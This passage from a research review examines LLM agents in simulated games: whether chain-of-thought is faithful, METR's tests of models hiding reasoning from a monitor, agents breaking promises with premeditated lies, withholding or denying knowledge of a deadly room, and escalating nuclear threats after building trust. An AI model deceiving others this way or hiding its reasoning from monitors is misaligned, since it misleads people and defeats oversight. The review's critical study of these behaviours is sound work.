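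Sobotka and colleagues partly tested this with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 mini, which did not. The two reasoning models reported their beliefs much more accurately in almost every task and mostly did not prefer one letter, while GPT-5.4 mini still preferred B. The reasoning models also stayed closer to ideal belief updating over long games, although they too got worse. The researchers saw Claude write down its beliefs about the opponent in its reasoning before choosing, which may explain some of the improvement.

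More accurate reports are not necessarily faithful. The companies don't give outsiders access to these models' internal activity, so the researchers could not compare the stated beliefs with decoded ones. They published a detailed payoff comparison only for GPT-5.4 mini. Acting on its own stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in 8.5% of trials in two-action games and 28.1% in three-action games. Even a model that answers immediately can therefore play simple games well, but the gap between belief and action returns when there are more options.

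### When the task is too hard to do without writing

METR argues that an unfaithful chain of thought can still be informative if the model needs it to do the task. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. The researchers measured each clue's difficulty by checking how often a model could decode it when it had to answer immediately.

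METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out steps. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than faithfulness as defined here, because a model that shows the arithmetic would pass even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. Under METR's stricter standard, which required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were difficult.

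METR also had another model, o3, read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the agent had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. That would be too many false alarms for a rare behaviour, because if one run in 100 used a clue, only about one alarm in five would be correct. The setting was also artificial, since the prompts pushed the models hard to use the clues and the honest solutions came from easier problems with different prompts. Expert prompters spent 119 hours trying to make the models hide their reasoning and failed when the clues were difficult, but METR notes that training a model to hide it might succeed.

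Many decisions in simulated games are probably not hard enough for this argument to apply. In two-action games, GPT-5.4 mini could nearly always choose well when answering with a single letter. In the one-round dilemmas run by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time with or without reasoning, so the written reasoning was not necessary for that choice. A low opening offer can also easily sway a model without any written reasoning, and METR expects such simple influences to be hard to detect.

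Written reasoning is more likely to produce the choice when a decision combines several inferences. In the repeated games, beliefs about the opponent's type became less accurate when the opponent's strategy also depended on the type of round. This change made GPT-5.4 mini less accurate, but the reasoning models did better with it, probably because they could work through the extra evidence in writing. Calculating poker odds, comparing many possible coalitions or planning to mislead another agent over several rounds might also require written steps, though a stronger model may not need them.

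The poker agents discussed earlier needed to compare two probabilities, and their written reasoning showed the comparison. It did not reliably show why they then called when their rule required a raise. Written steps are most informative about the calculation. Even in a hard decision, a simple preference for caution, fairness or the letter A can determine the choice without appearing in those steps.

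Researchers can run a decision many times with and without written reasoning to get some idea of whether the reasoning is needed. If the choices match, the text may have been unnecessary. If they differ, as GPT-4o's did in the public goods game, writing the reasoning probably affected the choice. Outsiders can't make this comparison when a model always reasons, and they can't edit reasoning that they see only in summary.

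## Do agents do what they tell one another they will do?

Agents often break the promises they make to one another. When experimenters asked agents to write a private plan first, the agents usually mentioned in it that they would break their promise, so the plan could accurately predict their behaviour even when their public message was false. How often agents deceive, and whether they lie or stay silent to do it, depends heavily on the game and on what the experimenters ask them to write.

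### Deceit and unfaithful reasoning

An agent may deliberately mislead others about what it will do. Suppose the seller who can get 400 elsewhere writes privately that it will try a bluff first but accept 450 if it has to. It tells the buyer that it will refuse any offer below 480. The buyer holds firm at 450, and the seller accepts. The seller's private reasoning correctly predicted its action, even though its message to the buyer was false.

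Suppose instead that the seller had privately resolved to refuse anything below 480, told the buyer so, and then accepted 450. The buyer would have seen the same behaviour, but this seller did not intend to mislead. Either it changed its mind when the buyer held firm, or its private reasoning was a poor guide to its choice.

A researcher who sees only the messages and actions can't tell these cases apart. With the agent's private reasoning, the researcher can compare it with the message to test for deceit, and with the action to test whether the reasoning predicts behaviour. A plan that predicts the action may still be unfaithful, because it can leave out why the agent chose to bluff. The same comparisons apply to signals in a simulated nuclear crisis, promises between allies in games such as Diplomacy, and claims in business negotiations.

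### Promises that the experimenters assigned

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six one-round games with three to five players. In three of the games, players choose between two options: whether to order a cheap or an expensive dish when the table splits the bill, whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go, or whether to volunteer for a burden that somebody must bear. In the other three, players pick a number from 0 to 5: how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to put into a common pot, or how much effort to put into a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes.

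A program, rather than the models, chose the announcements. It went through every strategically distinct combination, told the model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, and asked for its actual action. The other players existed only as announcements in the prompt. Every model therefore had the same opportunities to break a promise.

Breaking a promise is not always harmful and can make every player better off. In the three-player fishing game, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing if the total catch exceeds 9. Suppose the model has announced that it will take 2 fish and the other two players have announced 4 each. If all three keep their word, the total is 10 and everyone gets nothing. If the model takes 1 fish instead and the others keep their word, the lake survives, the model gets 1 and the others get 4 each. Any other catch would leave the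 model with nothing.

Shi and colleagues classified each broken promise by its effect on the model's own payoff and on a measure of the group's welfare, assuming that the others kept their promises. Models broke their promises in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain without harming the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where they could gain at its expense. They did so in 27.7% of the cases where it would help the group but not themselves, and in 19.3% of the cases where it would benefit neither.

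On average, models broke 56.6% of their assigned promises, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of this may be indifference to the announcement. An agent that ignored its own announcement and looked only at the rules and the others' announcements would match its own by chance half the time in games with two options and one time in six in games with six. It would therefore break 50% and 83.3% of its promises respectively, or 66.7% on average across the six games. GPT-5-mini broke 66.7% of its promises at every group size. Shi and colleagues had also told the models to maximise their payoffs, and in a single round with an assigned promise, they had no reason to keep it for its own sake.

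Another model, GPT-5.1, then rated how far the written reasoning acknowledged the breach in 20,428 cases. The reasoning did not mention the announcement in 49.6% of cases, and mentioned it only as a fact in another 4.3%. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms. Only 4.7% were classed as using explicit terms such as "lie" or "defect", and 11.5% showed strategic thinking, for instance about whether the others would keep their word.

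Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without verbalising that they are aware of doing so. If the two lowest ratings count as unaware, the paper's figures support this for only four of the nine models. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano raise the total considerably. Those two categories contain 85% and 89% of their breaches, compared with 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B. The models were also told to give their action before their reasoning, so some of the reasoning may be justification written after the choice.

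Reasoning that omits the announcement can still be faithful. If GPT-5-mini paid no attention to its announcement, then leaving it out was accurate. An apparent admission of deceit can also be made up. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 5 fish and wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The experimenters had assigned that announcement, so the model could not have made it for that reason. In another example, Qwen3-30B argued that it should honour its promise to take no fish, but its recorded action was to take 5. Unless the record is wrong, the action contradicted the reasoning, which showed no sign of planned deceit.

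### Plans written before the announcement

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement after reading any earlier ones, and chose its action after reading all the announcements. Agents then rated how much they trusted each other from 1 to 5, and the program included those ratings in the next planning prompt.

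Shi and colleagues called a broken announcement premeditated if the agent announced something different from its private plan and then followed that plan. They called it impulsive if the agent announced its plan honestly but then did something else.

The table covers groups of five copies of the same model. It gives the share of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaches that were premeditated.

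| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a bill | 96.7% (99.9%) | 26.7% (98.1%) | 98.4% (99.8%) |
| Crowded bar | 49.3% (32.3%) | 36.6% (73.8%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Volunteering | 29.2% (4.5%) | 61.9% (44.4%) | 65.7% (87.0%) |
| Fishing | 74.2% (54.2%) | 53.8% (89.2%) | 10.2% (27.7%) |
| Common pot | 25.5% (92.2%) | 19.8% (91.9%) | 87.6% (94.6%) |
| Lowest effort | 15.3% (75.8%) | 0% | 25.0% (75.2%) |

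Each cell represents 1,000 decisions, so about 79% of all breaches were premeditated (93% for Llama, 74% for Claude and 65% for GPT-5.2). The share was above 90% in the three cells with the highest breach rates. No single model ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, although Shi and colleagues write that one did. Claude's breach rate ran from 0% to 61.9% and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. These ranges are still too wide for one game to show how honest a model is.

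In the bill-splitting game, breaking an announcement is different from refusing to cooperate. Five diners split the bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to a diner and costs 8, and the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays one-fifth of the extra cost, 1.2, for a net gain of 3.8. Each of the other four loses 1.2. Each diner ends up with 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish, compared with 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

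GPT-5.2 agents usually announced the cheap dish but always ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00. Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99. They gave each other an average trust rating of only 1.07, although nearly all were cooperating. Agents can also become honest without becoming cooperative. Claude broke all its announcements in the first round and 6% in the second, but its payoff hardly changed from 2.00 because it kept ordering the expensive dish and had mostly just stopped promising to order the cheap one.

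GPT-5.2's breaches in the volunteering game were mostly impulsive. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis covering these experiments, suggests that the GPT-5.2 agents intended to volunteer but withdrew when they saw that others had also offered. An agent that withdraws gains 1 if another agent still volunteers, but everyone loses 5 if all the volunteers withdraw.

The plans are weaker evidence of prior intent than the high percentages suggest. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The program also showed agents their own plans before they made their announcements and again before they acted. Agents may have followed their plans because they had just read them, just as the navigation agents studied by Okcu and colleagues followed reasoning written for a different situation.

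In mixed groups, an agent's honesty and payoff depended on which other models were present. A single Llama agent that announced first in a group with four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round in the bill-splitting game, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Shi and colleagues think that Llama treats announcements as commitments and the other models treat them as non-binding. But Llama also ordered the cheap dish when other Llama agents were announcing the expensive one, so trust in announcements can't be the whole explanation.

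### When agents can stay silent

Requiring agents to make an announcement may itself have led them to plan a false one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues investigated this in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, using a simulation with no payoff table and no compulsory messages. Four GPT-5.4 agents, at low reasoning effort, gathered resources around a settlement that would die if its food or water ran out. Each agent could see events only in its own region. In each round, agents wrote a private plan, could send messages, and then acted. The prompts did not mention deception or honesty.

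In "aligned" groups, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive. In competitive groups, each agent's goal was to finish with the most resources. Mixed groups had two aligned agents, one competitive agent and one whose goal was to visit every region.

To label deception in the thesis, Shi used a program that compared each message with a log of what the sender had personally seen. The program counted a message as deceptive if the sender reported something that was not in the log, claimed that nothing notable had happened when something had, or described a large find vaguely. A language model then read the agent's private plan and labelled the round premeditated if the plan expressed an intention to deceive in the way the agent did. A plan to withhold information followed by silence also counted as premeditated.

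| Group | Deceptive messages | Rounds with premeditated deception | Rounds with impulsive deception | Premeditated rounds without a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% | 4.75% | 20.10% | 61.1% |
| Mixed | 19.31% | 10.15% | 12.20% | 85.2% |
| Competitive | 21.65% | 24.65% | 6.15% | 92.9% |

The first column gives percentages of the messages that the program could check. The next two give percentages of all agents' turns.

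The 28.65% for aligned agents probably does not measure lying in the ordinary sense. The program counted a message as a fabrication even when the sender was correctly passing on another agent's report about a region the sender had never visited. Agents could also easily misremember, because they had only a short summary of their two most recent rounds. Their plans seldom expressed an intention to mislead, which fits guesswork or error better than deceit.

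Fabrication rose from 5–15% of messages in the first round to 31–41% in the last. Shi links the rise to growing pressure on the settlement but notes that other things also changed during the game. For example, agents may have had more second-hand reports to repeat.

Premeditation looks much rarer here than in *When Agents Lie* partly because these percentages are shares of all turns, including honest ones, while the repeated-game figures are shares of broken announcements. Of the turns that involved deception, 19% were premeditated in aligned groups, 45% in mixed groups and 80% in competitive groups. The competitive figure is almost the same as the 79% average in the repeated games.

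Competitive agents planned most of their deception, but they carried it out mainly by saying nothing. In each of the three groups, agents both planned to deceive and sent a deceptive message in less than 2% of turns. Competitive agents sent about half as many messages as aligned ones. It is debatable whether their silence was deceptive, since an agent told to finish with the most resources has no obvious duty to tell its rivals where the food is.

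Shi gives three possible reasons why the simulation's results differed from those of the repeated games. Those games required agents to make an announcement, told them exactly when breaking it would benefit them, and used stage names such as "plan" and "announcement" that may have prompted them to think about the gap between the two. The simulation changed all three at once and used a different model, so its results don't show which one mattered. It still asked agents for a private plan each round, so it doesn't test whether they would plan to deceive without being asked to plan.

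### Withholding and denial in newer models

More recent models also withhold information that others need. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four different models chose among three rooms with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room scored 2, two agents sharing one scored 1 each, and an agent in the death room lost 1. One agent knew which room was the death room, and the others didn't know that anybody had this information.

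The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent, while Grok usually stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent somebody there. Only one run was classified as involving a false statement about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge, so a definition of deception limited to such statements would give a much lower rate. Casey and colleagues had told agents to maximise their scores and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret.

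The researchers classified behaviour using only messages and actions. They excluded the private thoughts that each agent wrote on request, noting that these are not the model's chain of thought. Their figures therefore don't depend on whether an agent reports its intentions honestly, but they can't show whether a silent agent had considered warning the others.

When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 90% to 0%. But the number of runs classified as false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied knowing. Grok produced 28 of the 42. Casey and colleagues suggest that the other agents now pressed the informed one to identify itself, so it had to disclose what it knew or lie.

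The announcement also made honest warnings more effective. In the original game, at least one other agent entered the death room in 88% of the runs where the informed agent was honest. When everyone knew that one agent was informed, this happened in only 1 of 229 such runs.

### Scoring action, reasoning and communication separately

In the settlement simulation, the aligned agents' false reports appeared in their messages but mostly not in their plans. Of these two kinds of text, only the plans showed the competitive agents' withholding. A researcher who read only the messages or only the plans would have missed much of what the other showed.

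M3-Bench scores agents' actions, written reasoning and messages. Xie and colleagues had eleven models and 50 people play each of its games with and without messages. Fixed rules scored the actions, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged the written reasoning. A language model labelled each message by its purpose, and the communication score included features such as the messages' effectiveness and whether words matched actions.

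Several reasoning models showed the same gap between reasoning and communication as DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale. On the hardest games, GPT-5 pro scored 92.0 for reasoning and 66.8 for communication, and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 90.0 and 67.8. Claude Opus 4.5 had similar scores for both, at 84.7 and 86.8. Xie and colleagues also report that people were more consistent across the three scores than the models were. That claim depends on their separate measure of consistency, because in the averages for the hardest games Claude's three scores lie within about 2 points of one another and the human scores within about 7.

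An agent can lose communication points for vague or ineffective messages as well as for lying, so a low score does not measure how often it lied. Similar scores for reasoning, communication and action also do not show that an agent's reasoning, message and action agreed with one another. An agent that planned a betrayal, convincingly reassured its ally and then carried out the plan might score well on reasoning and action. To identify the deceit, a judge would have to compare the intention in the agent's private text with what it told its ally.

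## Can agents forecast an opponent and act on the forecast?

In a simulated nuclear crisis, agents could often roughly predict their opponent's next move, but they missed some sudden attacks just before a deadline. They cited their forecasts when explaining their actions, but the prompt required this, and the study did not test whether a different forecast would have led to a different action. In a supply-chain game with measurable costs, teams of reasoning models spent less than teams of other models, but still gave too little weight to goods they had already ordered.

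### The crisis simulation

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One state had more nuclear weapons, and the other had larger conventional forces. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, an agent first wrote a reflection on the crisis, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast. It then predicted the opponent's next action and stated its confidence in the prediction. Finally, it chose a signal (the action it declared) and an actual action, which could differ from the signal. The program passed the text from each stage to the next. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signals only on the following turn, so a false signal could mislead an opponent only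 about later turns.

Agents chose from 30 actions that the prompt described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the agents didn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Returning to the original positions counted as 0, all-out conventional war as 100 and a first battlefield nuclear strike as 450. With some exceptions, the side whose action had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two numbers, and a lead of 5 points of territory ended the game.

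In about 650 choices, no agent picked any of the eight options for conceding ground. Payne suggests that the models' training may make concessions hard to learn, or that the agents thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The scoring may be a simpler reason, because an agent that conceded while its opponent didn't would lose territory.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
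|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts (approximate) | 190 | 180 | 280 |
| Average size of error, in points | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Average of actual minus predicted action | −6 | −55 | +43 |
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Own action within 50 points of own signal | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
| Own action above signal | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
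| Own action below signal | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how far its opponents would go, and Gemini tended to overestimate it. Claude had the smallest errors and almost no bias in either direction.

These scores depend heavily on how far the opponent escalated. A forecast of 50, a limited border incursion, counts as correct for anything from a return to the original positions to all-out conventional war. Among the nuclear options, a forecast that is off by one step usually counts as a miss. For example, the step above 450 is 575. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts came from its 40-turn game against itself, in which neither side went above 125. Payne also doesn't compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action, so the errors don't show how much the reasoning added.

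### Signals and accidents

Claude and GPT-5.2 did roughly what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Payne argues that Claude deliberately built trust and then exploited it. Claude's actions below 200 matched its signals 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 exceeded its signals, as did 60% of those above 500.

Sorting by the size of the action would produce some of this pattern by itself. An action of 40 can't exceed its signal by 50 points unless the agent had signalled a concession, whereas an unusually high action will often exceed whatever the agent signalled. However, the logs contain some evidence of intent. *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne's short article about the experiment, quotes one in which Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected continued restraint and that a dramatic escalation would exploit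 this mistake.

The program also added accidents. When an agent chose an action of 125 or more, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. The chance was greater if the agent had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. Only the affected agent learned that the escalation was accidental. There were 46 accidents, two of which turned GPT-5.2's choices of 725 and 950 into all-out nuclear war. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

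An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict and that Payne counts them among the models' own actions. The accidents may also distort the comparison of signals with actions. The percentages in the table imply that agents exceeded their signals about 105 times, and up to 46 of those could be accidents.

In at least one example, Payne did compare the signal with the accidental result. In turn 19 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose exactly that, but an accident raised the action to 1,000. Payne mentions the accident but still presents the turn as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation to strike by surprise.

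### Did the agents know how well they forecast?

Payne had the agents rate their own forecasting ability every turn, but he supports his conclusions about their self-knowledge with quotations instead of comparing the ratings with the forecast errors. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then in the same turn threatened to destroy the opponent's cities. GPT-5.2 wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but hadn't used this ability to make better predictions. Payne calls GPT-5.2's self-assessments accurate. A direct test would check whether an agent's high-confidence forecasts had smaller errors. Other researchers could run this test because Payne has published the game records.

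Some of the quotations repeat the agents' instructions. The profile of one state's leader described him as unpredictable, with an intuitive style and "bravado". Gemini, playing this leader, wrote that it intentionally used its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool, and Payne treats this as a sign of self-awareness. Claude, playing the same leader, also wrote about its reputation for unpredictability.

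The same problem affects the agents' assessments of each other. On the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and dangerously tolerant of risk. All three phrases closely follow the intelligence briefing GPT-5.2 had received about the opposing leader, although Payne says such descriptions emerged organically.

### The reversal under deadlines

Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others, which Payne calls open-ended, had only a general limit of 40 turns. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

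| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Much of the reversal comes from six games between Claude and GPT-5.2. Claude won all three open-ended games, and GPT-5.2 won all three with a deadline. If GPT-5.2's 12 results were shuffled at random between the two kinds of game, a split at least as uneven as the actual one, in either direction, would occur about 6% of the time. The same is true of Claude's results, but they are not independent of GPT-5.2's, because half of each model's games were against the other.

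GPT-5.2's behaviour changed more clearly than its results. Its average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline, while the averages for Claude and Gemini changed by 11 points or less. GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in every deadline game.

One game shows why a deadline might matter. The two sides were competing for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after 15 turns would get all of them. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponent, Claude, had noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals for five turns, and had forecast another conventional assault.

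In a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. It wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear demonstration (250). GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won. In both cases, Claude's forecast followed the opponent's past behaviour more than the incentives of a player with nothing left to lose. In the second, Claude considered GPT-5.2's desperation but gave it too little weight in the forecast.

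Payne chose these examples because they were striking, and it is unclear how typical they were. The main text presents the average errors as results from open-ended games, while the appendix gives the same numbers for the whole tournament. There are no separate figures for deadline games, so readers cannot tell how much worse the forecasts became.

The two kinds of game also differed in their stories, not just in whether they had a deadline. In one deadline scenario, agents were told that the side that struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would mean the overthrow of their government. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and shifts in power. Alarming wording probably doesn't explain the whole reversal, because GPT-5.2 won only two of its four games in the two scenarios with that wording and all four in the other deadline scenarios. Payne also mentions games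 with the first-strike story but no enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 remained restrained. Those games would be a much better comparison, but Payne doesn't say how many there were, and the paper's list of open-ended scenarios doesn't include that story.

Two of GPT-5.2's six deadline wins appear to have come in games that ended with its accidental all-out attacks, and Payne doesn't say whether GPT-5.2 would have won with the choices it originally made. The open-ended games also had a last turn. On turn 40 of one of them, Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) but instead threatened the opponent's cities (850), much as GPT-5.2 did as its deadlines approached.

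Payne suggests that training on human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that gives way when defeat is certain, but notes that outsiders can't confirm this. GPT-5.2 may instead have waited because it expected to have more time, which would also fit the results.

### Did the forecasts change the actions?

An agent wrote its forecast before it chose an action, so it can't have invented the forecast afterwards to justify that action. But it may have chosen the same action whatever it had forecast.

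The agents' explanations don't settle whether they acted on their forecasts, because Payne required them to connect the forecast to the action. Each agent had to write a "consistency statement" in the same response as its action. An agent whose action was below the level it had predicted for the opponent had to explain why this was the best strategy, and one whose action was at or above that level had to explain why it accepted the risk, given the stakes. Payne writes that this requirement reinforces the connection between thinking and acting.

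In some of the logs, the models follow these instructions closely. Before one of its nuclear attacks, GPT-5.2 wrote, "The risk acceptance is high but rational under existential stakes". Claude began one explanation by saying that it was escalating well above the action it had predicted from its opponent. Even an agent that had ignored its forecast would have had to write a similar sentence. The published format also puts the action before this explanation, as Chupilkin's did.

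Payne offers other evidence that the reasoning informed the decisions. The three models ranked in the same order for forecast accuracy and for wins, with Claude first in both. With three models, the rankings would match by chance one time in six. Under deadlines, GPT-5.2 won the most games despite making larger forecast errors than Claude. Payne also notes that Claude stated a limit on how far it would escalate and never exceeded it. This links Claude's actions to its stated preferences, but not to its forecasts.

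None of these analyses tests whether the forecasts changed the actions. A correlation between forecasts and actions wouldn't show this, because both would escalate as a crisis became more violent. Researchers could replace an agent's forecast of a nuclear strike with a forecast of restraint, keep everything else the same and see whether its action changed. Okcu and colleagues did something similar when they gave an agent reasoning from a different situation. Running some games without the consistency statement would show how much of the agreement came from requiring that statement.

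The scoring may also have made forecasts less useful than they would be in a real crisis. A higher action usually gained territory whatever the opponent did, so an agent could do well by escalating without predicting anything. Agents sometimes justified nuclear threats by predicting that the opponent would back down, but opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions.

### Planning around a delay

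Payne's simulation has no measure of how good an individual choice was, but a supply-chain task does, because every mistake adds to a measurable cost. Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used the beer distribution game, a classic exercise in management research, in *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, a short paper for the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems. A longer version, *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), gives the full costs.

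Four agents run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer for 20 periods. Each period, customers order between 0 and 8 units from the retailer, with every number equally likely. Each of the first three firms decides how much to order from the next one up the chain, and the manufacturer decides how much to produce. Storing a unit costs 0.5 per period, and owing a customer a unit costs 1.

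Ordering is difficult because a firm's supplier ships an order two periods after the firm places it, and the goods take another two periods to arrive. Suppose the retailer has 8 units fewer than it wants. It should order 8 extra units once. If it ignores the orders it has already placed, it will order 8 extra in each of the four periods before the first delivery arrives. It will then have 24 more units than it wanted, and storing them costs 12 per period. The wholesaler sees a surge in orders and may overreact in turn. Orders therefore tend to vary more at each step up the chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect.

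The researchers ran each type of team 32 times. The table shows the average total cost for all four firms when agents could see only their own stock and when they could see everyone's.

| Team of four | Own stock visible | All stock visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 751 | 585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 487 | 407 |
| GPT-4.1 | 642 | 586 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 567 | 412 |

The reasoning models' costs were 12% to 35% lower. For scale, four firms that each kept their starting stock of 12 units throughout would pay 480. All the agents had chain-of-thought prompts, so the other models also wrote out some reasoning. Other differences in training could account for some of the savings, especially between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Jiang and colleagues don't report how much costs varied between runs.

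Even the reasoning models didn't fully account for the delay. An agent that plans properly should reduce its next order by the same amount for a unit on its way as for a unit in stock. Jiang and colleagues estimated from the orders that agents in every type of team made a smaller reduction for units on the way. Their test shows the direction of this bias but not its size, so it can't show whether the reasoning models were less biased. The bullwhip effect also persisted, with order variance rising by 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 82.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

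A simple rule based on recent demand and incoming shipments showed neither problem to a statistically significant degree. Jiang and colleagues count this against the rule because they want a simulation that reproduces human mistakes. Avoiding these problems would be an advantage for an agent that has to plan well, although they don't report the rule's costs. In Deb and Krishnan's importing task, a fixed ordering rule had lower costs than two of the four models.

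Better reasoning by one agent could also make the whole team worse off. When agents saw only their own stock, replacing one of the three upstream agents with a reasoning model lowered that firm's costs but raised the team's total cost. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to self-interest and short-sightedness, and report that sharing information solved the problem. But the two prompts also gave different instructions. Agents without shared information had to decide "solely" from their own situation, while those with it were asked to make "globally optimal decisions". Some of the improvement may have come from that request rather than from the extra information.

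## Does reasoning lead to better deals in negotiation?

Reasoning usually helps two copies of a model reach a deal that is better for both of them, though it can cost several times as much. There is less evidence that it helps either side get a larger share. A good deal is weak evidence of good reasoning, because an agent can get one by luck or because the other side bargains badly.

### Turning reasoning on and off

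*The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) had models play three games with and without reasoning. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few items that they value differently. They talk for up to five turns, then each submits a list of the items it wants, and both get nothing if the lists conflict. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of letters, and the two must move the letters until their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, players with private values for a set of items agree on which to keep on a sinking balloon with a weight limit.

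Both players were copies of the same model with the same reasoning setting. They played 103 games in each of three languages: English, German and Italian. The score, out of 100, is the share of games completed within the rules multiplied by the average quality of the results. The table gives each model's score without and with reasoning, averaged over the three languages.

| Model | Deal or No Deal | Clean Up | Air Balloon Survival | All games |
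|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 → 84 | 71 → 96 | 83 → 98 | 61.1 → 92.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 25 → 79 | 74 → 96 | 85 → 97 | 61.4 → 90.5 |
| Claude 4 | 78 → 86 | 83 → 90 | 27 → 83 | 62.6 → 86.6 |
| Qwen3 80B | 18 → 59 | 32 → 86 | 7 → 81 | 19.0 → 75.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 7 → 11 | 16 → 24 | 10 → 11 | 10.8 → 15.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 → 21 | 28 → 5 | 42 → 19 | 35.7 → 15.1 |

Llama was the only model that did worse with reasoning. Its reasoning version was a separate model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Hakimov and colleagues suggest that this training may explain the drop. Qwen3's two versions are also separate models, so its gain of 56 points may partly reflect other differences in training.

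GPT-5 gained most from reasoning in Deal or No Deal, where Claude 4 was already good without it, while Claude gained most in Air Balloon Survival, where GPT-5 was already good. If reasoning improved a general bargaining skill, the gains would probably be more alike. Some of them may come from following the rules better. In Deal or No Deal, for example, players got no second chance after breaking a rule. Qwen3 scored 0 in the English version of Air Balloon Survival without reasoning and 88.7 with it, and the 0 looks more like a failure to complete the games than a result of bad deals. Some of the prompts for this game also asked agents to write out their strategy before each proposal, so "without reasoning" is not quite accurate.

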